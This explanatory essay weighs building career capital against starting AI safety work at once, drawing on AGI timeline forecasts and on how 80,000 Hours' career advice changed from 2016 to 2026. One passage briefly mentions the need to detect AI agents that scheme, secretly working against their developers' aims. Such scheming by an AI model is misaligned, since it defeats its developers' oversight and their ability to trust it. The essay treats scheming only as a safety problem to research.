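# Building career capital or starting AI safety work now when transformative AI may be near

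## The choice and the terms used to discuss it

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including harm from systems that people can no longer control. It employs technical researchers as well as policy staff, managers, lawyers and writers. Many people who want to join have little to offer yet, and the usual approach is to spend some years learning first, on the assumption that there will be time to use what they learn. Some forecasters now expect AI to transform society within a few years, while others expect it to take decades. The value of a long training depends a good deal on who is right.

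A hypothetical 22-year-old with a new computer science degree has two offers, a junior engineering job at a small AI safety organization and a place on a five-year doctorate in machine learning. In the job, her work could help the field this year. She would learn which problems its researchers take seriously and meet the people who do the hiring. But her early output would probably be modest, her employer might have little time to teach her, and some senior research posts might stay closed to her. The doctorate would give her time to learn how to choose a research problem and see it through, along with a credential that universities and governments recognize. She would also give up most of what she could have contributed during those five years. If, by the time she finished, AI systems had taken over the kind of research she trained for, or companies and governments had made the decisions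 she hoped to influence, much of the training would have come too late.

### Career capital and direct work

What the doctorate would build is career capital. 80,000 Hours, in *How to get good at something useful*, uses the term for anything that puts a person in a better position to make a difference later. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good; its name refers to the hours in a typical working life.) The guide divides career capital into five components:

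- Skills and knowledge, such as the graduate's ability to design an experiment on a large AI model.
- Connections, such as a supervisor who later recommends her to a government team.
- Credentials, meaning whatever convinces an employer that the skills are real. A doctorate does this, and so can a public collection of working code.
- Character, which includes integrity and sound judgment. Colleagues and incentives shape it, so a job that rewards cutting corners can reduce it.
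- Runway, the length of time she could live without an income. An engineer's salary would normally build this faster than a doctoral stipend.

Direct work is a job whose output itself helps reduce AI risk. An engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities does direct work, and so does an accountant who keeps the engineer's organization solvent.

A person can gain career capital but not enough to justify the wait. 80,000 Hours compares two years at a nonprofit with two years at the consulting firm Deloitte followed by a move to the same nonprofit. The detour makes sense only if it leads to a significantly more senior post, since otherwise the person has lost two years of useful work. The nonprofit job may also be better training, because it teaches more about the problem and brings contacts who care about it.

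The required gain depends on the career horizon, the number of years a person can still use the career capital she builds. Retirement limits that horizon, so a 22-year-old who learns public speaking has decades more to give talks than a 64-year-old does. AI may set an earlier limit. Even a short horizon can leave room for training. By the guide's rough estimate, if a year of preparation makes someone 30 percent more productive for the next four years, she gains more work than she loses during the year of preparation.

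### Three dates that are easy to confuse

Forecasts of when "AI arrives" may refer to any of three events. The broadest is transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which wanted a term based on AI's effects on the world rather than its resemblance to a human mind. A system that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might qualify if it sped up technological progress enough, even if it were useless at most jobs.

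Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Forecasters use very different tests for it. Nikola Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* counts a system as AGI if it can perform 95 percent of the remote labor that existed in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey with a stricter standard. A system on the market must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates to such differences in definition and treats AGI as a family of related concepts.

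Automated AI R&D is reached when AI systems can do AI research and development without people. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, a leading AI company, describes this in *Automating AI Research* (2026) as having a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He gives it a probability of more than 60 percent by the end of 2028. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026 why he pays particular attention to when this will happen. He said that once an AI agent can do AI research, each leading company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers on the chips it has, expanding the AI research workforce about a thousandfold. Chips would still limit how many experiments they could run, but Todd cited an estimate by the research group Forethought that five years of progress could plausibly happen in one.

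If that is right, AGI would follow automated AI R&D quickly, and Jurkovic concludes that the choice of definition hardly matters. Other forecasters are less sure that the gap would be short. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Coding is only part of research, so a company could pass this milestone and still need people to decide which experiments to run. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the group's forecasters modeled the time from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He capped the gap at two, five or ten years in three quarters of his simulations and set no cap in the rest. Someone who treats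 a forecast of coding automation as a forecast of AGI could therefore be wrong by most of a decade.

Transformative AI and AGI can also arrive at different times. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute seem to allow for AI transforming the world before any system meets the survey's strict definition of AGI. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to or greater than that of agriculture, but their median answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is an average and the second is derived from medians, and because the AGI question was about when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

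The date that matters most to a person depends on their work. In Jurkovic's scenario, AI agents make up most of the effective workforce at the leading companies about a year before AGI, so a technical researcher would be affected early. A diplomat's busiest years might come later. 80,000 Hours expects the most consequential moments to come when society deploys truly advanced systems, perhaps irreversibly, or when governments sign key treaties.

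### Timelines, and why a median is not a deadline

In AI safety, a person's timelines are the probabilities she assigns to different arrival dates for transformative AI. Her timelines are short if she assigns a large share of that probability to about the next five years. Suppose the graduate holds the following view, with made-up numbers.

| Transformative AI arrives | Her probability | If she starts the doctorate now |
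|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 30% | Before she finishes |
| In 5 to 10 years | 20% | Up to 5 years after she finishes |
| In 10 to 20 years | 20% | 5 to 15 years after |
| In 20 to 40 years | 20% | 15 to 35 years after |
| Later or never | 10% | More than 35 years after, or never |

Her median is ten years, since she puts half of the probability before that date and half after. By her own numbers, there is a 30 percent chance that transformative AI arrives before she finishes the doctorate, and a 50 percent chance that she gets more than five working years before it arrives. She would overlook this spread if she treated the median as a deadline and planned on five years of study followed by five years of work. A friend who put only 5 percent on the first five years and 45 percent on the next five would have the same median, but much less reason to fear that a doctorate would come too late.

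A median also doesn't get one year closer with each year that passes. Suppose five years go by without transformative AI, and the graduate learns nothing else relevant. She removes the first row and scales up the others until they add to 100 percent again. If the probability within each row is spread evenly, her new median is twelve and a half years away, further than her original median was at the start.

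In practice, people learn a lot in five years, and their medians change a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records the AGI medians of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters. In 2018, his forecasts implied a median of about 2070. By the end of 2022 it was 2027, and in January 2026 it was the end of 2030. A student who relied on the 2018 figure when starting a five-year doctorate that year would have graduated when Kokotajlo's forecast was very different. In February 2026, Jurkovic added a note to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* that put his median at the end of 2029, two years later than in the original post. In November he moved it back to around the end of 2027.

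Newspapers often report a forecast as a single year and leave out the range. The AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for the milestones it described, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 2031. When the group released new forecasts, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new medians, which made the change look larger than it was, and some wrote as if the group had been confident of 2027. AI Impacts, in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, urges writers to quote a range instead, and gives 2048 to 2103 as an example for the full automation of work. A range that wide is awkward to plan around, but it represents the surveyed experts' views more fairly than a single year.

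Since its later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who expects governments to slow it down would need to add some time to the group's dates.

### Who faces the choice

The choice is starkest for students, because they have the most to gain from training and the least to offer without it. Todd pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that someone starting college now might not have graduated if AGI came in 2029. But he guessed that a person who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. A difference that large would give a young person reason to accept some risk of starting work too late to help.

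Mid-career professionals already have career capital, though often in the wrong field, so their question is usually how much retraining they need. Rashida Polk had been a nurse for eight years when she decided to work on preventing pandemics. 80,000 Hours reports that she joined the Horizon Fellowship, which helps people move into technology policy, and within two years was working on congressional hearings about the origins of COVID-19. An engineer or civil servant could take the same route into AI policy without another degree. Further qualifications would add little to what senior officials can do, so they have less reason to put off direct work, although they may still have to choose between a post that deals with AI now and one that could give them more influence in a few years.

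For many people the choice is less stark than it was for the graduate, because a single job can both train and contribute. Daniel Ziegler left college able to code and wanting to do safety research. He asked Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, how best to enter the field, spent six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning with a housemate, and then took a research engineering job on OpenAI's safety team. 80,000 Hours estimates that this saved him at least several years. Fellowships of three months to two years now similarly combine work and instruction, and a doctoral student can write her thesis on a safety problem. Other people may be unable to start safety work now, because many AI safety jobs attract a large number of applicants for each place. Todd advises people who receive no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere.

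### The three positions and the questions that divide them

People who favor starting now hold that anyone who plans to do one thing in order to do another later should try the second thing immediately, a rule Jurkovic calls "speedrun everything." People who favor building career capital first hold that training can make newcomers so much more useful that they should accept some risk of being too late. Others hold that the choice should depend on each person's career stage and personal fit, meaning how well that person is likely to do in a role compared with others who might do it.

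They disagree most obviously about how much time is left, since a skill that takes five years to learn is worth little if transformative AI arrives in four. But two people with the same timelines can still give the graduate opposite advice. One may think that effort has more leverage if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have prepared for it. Leverage here means how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline is correct, regardless of how likely that timeline is. The other may reply that the graduate could do very little in so short a time and should plan for the futures in which she can do more.

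They may also disagree about whether the skills will keep their value. AI could learn to do the research that a doctorate teaches before the graduate finishes hers, or it could make a well-trained person more productive by taking over routine work. They may disagree, too, about how quickly newcomers become useful. If she could do valuable work within a few months of starting the job, the field would lose nearly a year of that work for each year she studied. If she would need several years of close supervision in any case, it would lose much less.

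## How career advisers changed their advice as forecasts shortened

80,000 Hours has given career advice since 2011 and has often explained publicly why it changed its mind. Its advice on career capital moved toward acting sooner as AI forecasts shortened, but the biggest change, away from consulting and other general training, had mostly other causes and came years before the organization called AGI by 2030 plausible. In its 2025 and 2026 advice, it began explicitly citing shorter AI forecasts as a reason for shorter plans.

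| Date | Advice on career capital | AI forecast at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Early on, put flexible career capital ahead of immediate impact; consulting is one good source | A significant chance of superintelligence this century |
| 2017–2019 | Consulting was oversold; build capital for a specific path | None in the main correction |
| 2023 | Get good at something useful; don't feel obliged to work on AI at once | "The next few decades," with a ten-year median as an illustration |
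| 2025 | Consider plans that pay off sooner | AGI plausible by 2030 |
| 2026 | Invest in yourself, but expect more from any delay if your horizon is short | About a 10 percent chance that automated AI R&D begins in 2026, and 60 percent by the end of 2028 |

The forecasts refer to different events. Superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, would probably come after automated AI R&D, so some of the apparent drop from a century to a few years comes from the change of milestone.

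### 2016: general training first

In *80,000 Hours*, the book version of the organization's career guide, Todd (2016) advised graduates to look for jobs that offered both impact and career capital, and to lean toward career capital if they had to choose. He gave the cautionary example of Kate (a pseudonym), who joined a nonprofit straight from university and soon found she could not advance much further. She went back to the corporate sector for several years and would have been ahead if she had started there. Leaders of effective nonprofits had told 80,000 Hours that people usually advance faster in business because the training is better, and that they hired from business. Todd added that most people do their best work in middle age, so a graduate had decades to use what she learned.

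Todd wanted career capital to be flexible, meaning useful in many kinds of job. Pablo (2022), on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, traces this recommendation to an article Todd wrote in October 2014. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others, and 80,000 Hours grew up within it. For people who were especially uncertain, the book's suggestions included technology companies, management consulting and the four big accounting firms. Consulting firms trained people hard, surrounded them with productive colleagues and gave them a credential other employers respected. Rob Mather, who founded the Against Malaria Foundation, had started out in sales and consulting. But Todd also wrote that anyone with a clearer idea of what they wanted to do could probably find something better than consulting.

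Todd already used fast progress in AI as a reason for flexibility, though not for haste. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had predicted in 2014 that a computer would need ten years to beat the best human player at the board game Go, but Google DeepMind's program did it in March 2016. Two researchers had estimated that about half of all jobs were at high risk of automation within twenty years. Todd concluded that graduates should learn skills, such as management and marketing, that would stay useful as particular jobs disappeared.

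His forecast for more advanced AI was much vaguer. He reported in an appendix on global problems that many experts saw a significant chance of superintelligence during the century, and that solutions to its risks seemed several decades off. AI researchers surveyed around then gave, in aggregate, a 50 percent chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. On such a forecast, a graduate with a forty-year career ahead would lose little by spending a few years at a consulting firm.

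Todd did write in the book that early help could be particularly valuable in areas where little work had been done. By his figures, AI safety was one of them, with funding well under $10 million a year. That gave people a reason to enter the field early even if AI was decades away. He also thought direct work could build career capital. Niel Bowerman, for example, had campaigned on climate change as a student and helped start a think tank, and he used the skills and contacts he gained when he moved to working on other risks.

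### 2017–2019: the consulting correction

80,000 Hours soon decided that readers had taken the consulting advice too far. It had tried to clarify its view as early as 2015, and in its 2017 annual review it listed promoting prestigious corporate jobs among its likely mistakes. Its fullest correction was a November 2019 article by Todd. 80,000 Hours now estimated that someone with an offer from a top consulting firm had at least a 65 percent chance of finding a better option by searching more widely. The alternatives included research assistant jobs at think tanks, jobs in legislators' offices or at leading AI companies, and graduate study in economics or machine learning. The organization's advisers had met people with doctorates from top programs in relevant fields who believed they still needed some time in consulting. Todd partly blamed the old guide, saying readers had remembered the striking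 idea that a consultant might do more good than a nonprofit worker but had forgotten the qualifications.

Several of his reasons reflected changes in the work 80,000 Hours wanted people to do eventually. It was now steering them toward specialized research and policy jobs, and consulting was a roundabout way into those. It had also become less keen on earning to give (taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary), which had been one of the main uses of a corporate career. Because the organization had become more confident about which problems mattered most, it placed less value on being able to switch between them.

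Todd also drew on the careers of people the organization had advised. Over seven years, some had taken prestigious corporate jobs and later returned to work on pressing problems. Most did not seem to have gained more useful skills or reached more senior positions than people who had worked on those problems throughout. Lewis Bollard, who later joined Open Philanthropy, spent a year at the consulting firm Bain. He called it "sort of a cop out" and doubted that he had learned much of use outside the industries he advised.

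This evidence is weak because it consists of advisers' impressions of people who had chosen their own paths. Todd acknowledged that the former consultants were not clearly worse off either. But the case for consulting depended on the claim that it put people ahead, and after seven years the advisers saw no clear sign that it did.

The correction came mainly from new priorities and disappointing results, not from shorter AI timelines. Todd gave no AI forecast. He wrote that several years earlier a sense of urgency had made the organization less keen on consulting, but that more recently it had become unsure how much urgency should count.

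Advisers began to recommend career capital aimed at a particular kind of work instead of flexible capital. 80,000 Hours described the trade-off in *Career capital*, an article in a series it stopped updating in 2023. Specialist knowledge and contacts are often necessary for the most valuable jobs, but they lose value if circumstances change. On balance, the organization favored specializing, with some backup options. It also noted that the natural first step toward a top job was often the best training for it, in which case there was little trade-off.

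The article treated the choice between working as an AI safety engineer now and doing a doctorate as a hard case, much like that of the graduate with two offers. It advised counting only the career capital that the doctorate would add beyond what the job would provide, and allowing for the chance of losing interest in helping while studying. Informal polls suggested that this chance might be quite high each year. The organization thought either choice could be better, and its comparison did not include a date for AGI.

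### The complaint that the advice kept reversing

Some readers found these changes hard to follow. The sharpest objection came from lexande, in *Towards Better EA Career Advice* (EA stands for effective altruism) and in forum comments from April 2019. According to lexande, 80,000 Hours told people in 2016 to build career capital because their impact would come later, but by 2018 it was telling them to take jobs with high immediate impact or to acquire very specific skills as fast as possible. Then, in what looked to lexande like a return to the 2016 advice, a writer who was about to join its staff told early-career readers in 2019 that they should often be building capital for where they wanted to be in five or ten years.

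It also seemed to clash with a recent annual report, in which 80,000 Hours had written that in some fields it was much more valuable to have committed people now than later, and that this difference appeared to be growing, "making career capital less valuable." The argument was based on urgency, although the quoted passage did not link it to an AI forecast.

The second part of the objection was that nobody can target narrow skills five to ten years ahead, because the shortages will have changed by then. Someone might spend those years preparing for operations work, such as finance, hiring and office management, at an effective altruist organization. If the field had filled up in the meantime, she could be worse off than if she had followed an ordinary career and donated part of her salary. The career advisers had already lost confidence in long-term plans around consulting or technology startups,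 which people had made on their earlier recommendation.

The writer of the 2019 post replied that she had not meant to announce a new position. 80,000 Hours still wanted most people to have a specific plan, and to go straight into the field if they could or train elsewhere if not. She agreed that future needs were hard to predict but thought the recommended fields were unlikely to become useless. Someone who prepared for a government job in AI policy could move to a think tank or to another area of technology policy. A field filling up would be good news, since more people would be working on the problem. A member of staff added that the organization's views would keep changing, though more gradually, and that readers should adjust their plans gradually and cautiously. The organization also put warnings on outdated pages, in one case on the day of the complaint.

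lexande answered that good news for the problem could still be bad news for the person who had trained to work on it, and that an adviser has a responsibility to her as well. The adviser's reply does work better for AI policy, where neighboring jobs use much of the same knowledge, than for someone with narrower skills. But the operations example has aged in the adviser's favor. When Qureshi (2026) interviewed Todd for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that many organizations still named operations among their biggest shortages. A shortage does not guarantee any particular applicant a job, and this is only one case, but it suggests that some needs last long enough to train for. Todd also said that anyone who had worked in business might have the skills, which is some consolation for readers who took the 2016 advice.

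If anything, these critics thought 80,000 Hours had moved too far from general career capital, not that it was too slow to send people into direct work. lexande thought that advising against flexible capital was probably wrong. *The career and the community* (2019), an essay from the month before, warned that readers who heard about a "skill gap" might concentrate on skills and neglect networks and reputation. They could then do less good over their careers than if they had never read the advice, since people usually make the biggest difference later on.

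### 2023: no need to rush into AI

By the end of 2022, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. The new edition of the career guide that 80,000 Hours announced in September 2023 did not reflect that urgency, and two changes to its advice on career capital did not depend on when AI would arrive. 80,000 Hours' *What you should know about our updated career guide* (2023) explained that "get good at something useful" had replaced the old emphasis on transferable capital. The guide advised readers to choose a valuable skill that suited them and practice it, with concrete backup plans in case their first choice failed. As with the consulting correction, the stated reason was that people who concentrated on transferable skills might miss experience needed for the most valuable jobs, such as time in an AI lab. The edition also added character to career capital, because staff had become more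 concerned that people trying to do good might cause harm.

In a podcast episode that 80,000 Hours released the same year, Alex Lawsen, who had managed its career advisers, said that one common mistake was feeling the need to work on AI immediately. His interviewer described people who thought they had no time to build skills because transformative AI might come in the next few decades. Lawsen replied that a few decades was about the length of a career, so these people should still build career capital.

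He then gave the example of a ten-year median forecast, with the probability spread over many years, as in the graduate's case. Someone who would be far more useful after ten years of training might sensibly give up on contributing if transformative AI arrives early, and prepare for it arriving later. He could even imagine spending seven or eight years of a ten-year horizon on preparation.

Lawsen was partly reacting to what he had seen people do when they hurried. Some new graduates tried to teach themselves research alone, with little feedback and nothing to show a later employer. Others who might have become good researchers took organizing work they disliked. But he did not tell everyone to wait. He thought that anyone certain that AI was a few years away, and that all later work would be useless, should not spend a decade preparing. He also thought that someone offered a research engineering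 job on a respected alignment team, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, should take it, because the job would also prepare them for later work.

Lawsen's reasoning was sound for the timelines he described, but forecasts soon shortened. He thought a seven-year doctorate could be defensible for someone aiming at a research post in a major lab. A student who began one in 2023 would finish in 2030, and within two years of the interview 80,000 Hours was calling AGI by 2030 plausible. This does not prove Lawsen wrong, because he had allowed for the possibility that it would arrive early.

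### 2025: a change of strategy

In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put most of its new effort into helping people prepare for AGI. It called AGI by 2030 plausible though far from guaranteed, and said this was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It cited the combined forecast on the public forecasting site Metaculus, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI of what might limit the growth of AI systems, and Convergence Analysis's review of the arguments. It also cited insiders at AI companies, who know the technology well but whose employers benefit from expectations of rapid progress.

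In this case, the organization cited the forecast as a cause of the change. It suggested that readers check whether their plans matched their own best-guess timelines, and consider shortening the time before those plans produced results, whatever problem they worked on. It did not tell people to stop training or say how short a plan should be. It also went ahead with publishing its general career guide, which contained the older advice about building skills, as a book. The reasons were partly practical, since the text was nearly ready and under contract with a publisher. Staff also expected the book to reach more people and get them thinking about the impact of their careers.

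### 2026: a higher bar for delay

In its 2016 book, 80,000 Hours warned of two mistakes, failing to invest in yourself and failing to build flexible capital. In its 2026 guide, it kept the first, replaced the second with failing to find out what would advance you most efficiently, and added a third, "Waiting too long to have an impact." It also now treated a job at Deloitte, which it had presented in 2016 as a source of flexible capital, as a detour that readers had to justify.

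The new second mistake continued 80,000 Hours' correction of its advice on consulting. *Which jobs best advance your career?*, another chapter of the guide, notes that more than half of Harvard students go into consulting, finance, law or technology after graduating, and quotes a Dutch journalist who calls the first three a "Bermuda triangle of talent." To test whether prestige is the real attraction, 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that they could never tell anyone they had done the job. This test doesn't depend on AGI being near.

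The warning about waiting would apply even without AI, as the Deloitte comparison shows, but AI makes it stronger. In its guide, 80,000 Hours accepts that a decade of preparation for work on global health or climate change could easily be worthwhile if the world stays fairly normal, because the best opportunities to help are disappearing slowly. But it tells readers who expect AI to change everything within five years that "your bar for delaying your impact will need to be a lot higher."

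Some delay can still be justified with only five years left, though the bar is higher. Readers who are unsure when AI will arrive can work out one horizon for an early arrival and another for a late one, then average them. How much to hurry also depends on the work. People who spread ideas or build a movement get compounding returns from starting early, whereas in alignment research the total amount done before AGI matters most.

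Much of the 2016 advice remains. The chapter still opens with Kate's story and includes the figures on when people reach their peak, and career capital is still "(normally)" the top priority at the very start of a career. But the introduction now includes a warning about the opposite mistake, which is collecting credentials for years when one could have done something meaningful much sooner.

The forecasts that accompanied the book, published in May 2026, were the shortest yet. Todd told Qureshi that in February he had been "pretty shocked" to hear forecasters with some of the best records put the chance of automated AI R&D starting that year at about 10 percent. He also cited Clark's forecast for the end of 2028. He thought people without an AI background could move into many communications, policy and operations roles within a couple of months, after some intensive reading, a short course,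 a sample project and a lot of conversations with people in the field. This advice reflected both urgency and changes in the field, which now needed a wider range of people and had more fellowships to bring them in. Because he also planned for scenarios in which AGI took much longer, he did not want everyone to bet on the earliest date.

Jurkovic advises people who expect AGI in about three years to "speedrun everything" and skip the preparation, whereas 80,000 Hours asks people to weigh preparation against starting immediately. Much of the difference comes from the forecasts, since Todd also gives weight to much later dates.

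## The case for entering AI safety work now

In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic would skip preparation such as spending a year at a machine learning company unrelated to AGI in order to get hired by an AGI company afterwards. He would instead apply to the AGI company now or look for a much faster way in. The broader case for starting now does not depend on timelines as short as his. Its supporters argue that a year of work is usually worth more the earlier it comes, and that arriving too late is a worse mistake than hurrying unnecessarily.

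### Early work in a growing field

Todd argued for the value of early work in a comment on Lawsen's *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* (2023). Lawsen had taken a Metaculus forecast of AGI at face value and assumed that all work after AGI would be useless. On those assumptions, a career postponed by six years would keep about 45 percent of its value, so the delay would be worthwhile if it made the person a little more than twice as effective.

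Todd objected that this treated every year of work before AGI as equally valuable. He thought the AI safety field was probably growing by at least 40 percent a year and, if AGI came soon, would still be growing by 10 to 20 percent or more when the danger arrived. That growth makes earlier work more valuable. For example, people who join this year have a year longer to recruit others than people who join next year, and the gain compounds. Todd concluded that, all else equal, a year of work now would be worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year a decade later.

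Compound growth would give roughly this range. A field growing 10 percent a year becomes 2.6 times as large in ten years, and one growing 20 percent a year becomes 6.2 times as large. Growing tenfold in that time would take average growth of about 26 percent a year, which is possible if the rate falls gradually from 40 percent. The field was still small two years after Todd's comment, when his *The case for prioritising AI risks* (80,000 Hours, 2025) put the number of people working full-time on the risks at under 10,000. At 40 percent a year, a field of 5,000 would double in about two years.

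The multiplier fits recruiters better than researchers, and it assumes that earlier work causes the field's growth. If people join mainly because AI is in the news, many would have come anyway, and an early recruiter only brings some of them in sooner. An early researcher does a larger share of the field's total work, but that does not by itself make her contribution larger. She solves the easiest problems and leaves harder ones for the people who follow, so they achieve less than they otherwise would have. Starting early adds to her contribution only if her results speed up later work or draw more people in.

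Lawsen agreed that the calculation should include growth, but replied that his example had also left out many other factors, and that many of those favored later work. People who work shortly before AGI will know much better what it will look like, so they are less likely to spend years on the wrong problem. Growth can also make experienced people more valuable. The field had mostly grown by adding junior people who needed direction, and a research lead can do more good when there are more junior people to guide.

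He also denied that a doctorate delays a whole career. Suppose the graduate with two offers has ten years before AGI. If she takes the job, she works all ten years, starting as a beginner. If she takes the doctorate, she spends five years on thesis research, some of it perhaps useful, and then works five years as a trained researcher. She gives up mostly her early years in the job, when she would have contributed least. This assumes that she learns at least as much from the doctorate as she would have from the job.

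Todd accepted that work could become more valuable as AGI approached and said he should have mentioned this. Neither of them measured the effects, and Todd had said from the start that their size was hard to estimate. His figure of 3 to 10 is therefore most plausible for someone who would recruit, teach or start an organization. It is a poor estimate of what the graduate would lose by studying, because her first year in a research job would not compound in the same way.

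### Work that has to happen in order

Todd also argued in his comment that a hundred researchers working for one year would achieve far less than ten working for ten years, even though both groups put in a hundred person-years. When the result of one experiment determines what the next should be, the second experiment cannot start until the first has finished, however many people are available.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2014) called this effect "serial depth" in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* and compared it to building a skyscraper, where each story has to wait for the one below. He agreed that nobody should save all the research for the final year. But he was less certain about serial depth than about any other factor he considered, and the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most. If safety research is similar, the sequence argument is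 a reason to begin a few years before transformative AI arrives, but gives little reason to hurry if it is decades away.

Ord thought that most direct research should wait. Anyone working on a distant threat may pick the wrong risk or the wrong part of a risk, or solve a problem that mainstream researchers would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He thought early effort should go into general resources such as skills, money and a larger movement.

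When Ord gave his reasons for waiting in 2014, a recent survey of experts had put the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI at 2040. He expected the best career advice to change over the coming decades, perhaps from building the movement, to accumulating flexible resources, to doing specialist technical work. If transformative AI is now only a few years away, the last of those stages has already begun. His reasons for waiting then become reasons to start, because the threat is close enough to study and there is little time left to use general resources.

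Some tasks also have to come first because AI systems will take over the later ones. Jurkovic wrote in 2024 that the only things that matter are those that need to happen before AGI, since "AGI can do the rest." His main priority for the years before automation was finding safe ways to delegate research to AI agents. People would also need ways to tell whether those agents were scheming, meaning secretly working against their developers' aims. Nobody can leave these tasks to the agents, because people need the answers to decide whether to trust the agents. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* concludes that projects that advanced AI could do better in five to ten years should probably wait.

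One additional person's contribution to a sequence of steps is less clear. If a team is already working on the first step, a newcomer might help it finish sooner, or might mainly take up a supervisor's time. She brings the later steps forward only if she speeds up the slowest part or begins something nobody else has started. An experienced researcher can often do that, but the graduate probably could not in her first year. She might still be useful by the time the second step begins.

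### Which mistake is easier to correct

A person who is halfway through her training when transformative AI arrives has no time to change course, unlike someone who planned for an early date and turned out to be wrong. 80,000 Hours used this reasoning to encourage career changes in 2025. Todd argued that the chance of building powerful AI was unusually high until about 2030 and would decline after that. Readers who switched soon would be part of the transition if it came in those years. If it did not, they would "have time to return" to their previous path and would have learned about an important technology. He also thought that switching often took little effort, since many people could find a job after about 100 hours of reading and conversations.

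Lawsen thought that flexibility could be a reason for either choice. It favors enrolling in a doctorate because a student whose forecast suddenly shortens can leave, whereas someone who has turned down a doctorate cannot start one immediately. But if forecasts shorten because AGI has just arrived, it is too late to leave and do something else. Evidence that AGI is further off usually comes while people can still act on it, which favors planning for an early date. He did not know which effect was larger.

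The argument is weaker when it is hard to return to one's previous career. Todd's figure of 100 hours can also be far too low. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* reports how one late-career switcher spent about 740 hours on the move between late 2023 and December 2024. About two-thirds went on courses, networking and private study. The rest included job applications and some paid operations work, so part of the time was already useful.

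*An AI safety career switch postmortem* (2026) describes a more painful case. Its author, a philosophy graduate in Canada who had worked as a software developer for about five years, decided in early 2023 to help AI researchers and policymakers understand each other. The author took a funded master's degree, briefed a senior official on safety research and completed a government internship. The author also applied to every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to organizations affiliated with the International AI Safety Report, but got no interviews. After a year of applying, the author "reached a personal breaking point" and gave up, but did not expect to regret the attempt.

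This person took the slower route of training first and applying afterwards, so their case is not simply evidence against starting now. They had assumed that jobs would exist. Applying in 2023, two years before graduating, might have shown them how few there were. Lawsen made the same point about doctorates. He was generally relaxed about them, but thought that enrolling before checking whether one could go straight into the work looked much more clearly like a mistake.

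Hurrying can also do harm that builds up slowly. *Broad Timelines*, Ord's 2026 essay for Forethought, lists projects that produce results only after several years, such as completing a doctorate, founding a research field or rising through a government. Most of them look worse than quicker projects when judged only on the next three years, so a person who applies that test every three years will never begin one. Each decision may look reasonable, but at 40 she could lack the expertise or seniority that she would have had time to acquire.

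A field can make the same mistake, and its reputation may not recover. Ord worries that if many years pass without the dramatic effects safety advocates have warned of, people will dismiss their ideas just when those ideas need to be heard. He advises advocates to be less willing to make statements that would discredit them if transformative AI came late.

Starting too late may be a worse mistake than starting too early, but it may also be less likely. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI in the next five years at about one in five. If he is right, there is a four in five chance that people who skip five years of training to be in time will have hurried unnecessarily. They may still be right to hurry, but that depends on how much the training would have helped, and not just on which mistake can be corrected.

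### Five hundred people and two dates

Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive can favor preparing for the nearer date. Suppose that only 500 people will ever work on AI safety, and that a planner thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in exactly 10 years or exactly 20. She wants to devote the same amount of work to each possibility. Assigning 250 people to each date now would give the later one more work, because if AI has not arrived after ten years, all 500 will spend the second decade preparing for it.

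| Plan for the first ten years | Total work for the 10-year date | Total work for the 20-year date |
|---|---|---|
| 250 people on each date | 2,500 person-years | 7,500 person-years |
| All 500 on the nearer date | 5,000 person-years | 5,000 person-years |

To prepare equally for both dates, she has to put everyone on the nearer one until it has passed. The result would be less extreme with other numbers. If she gave the nearer date a 30 percent chance and matched her effort to the probabilities, she would assign it 3,000 of the 10,000 person-years, or 300 of the 500 people. If the dates were equally likely but the second was only 15 years away, she would assign the nearer one 375 people. If the workforce were growing, she would assign more people to the nearer date, because even more people would be available in the years just before the later one.

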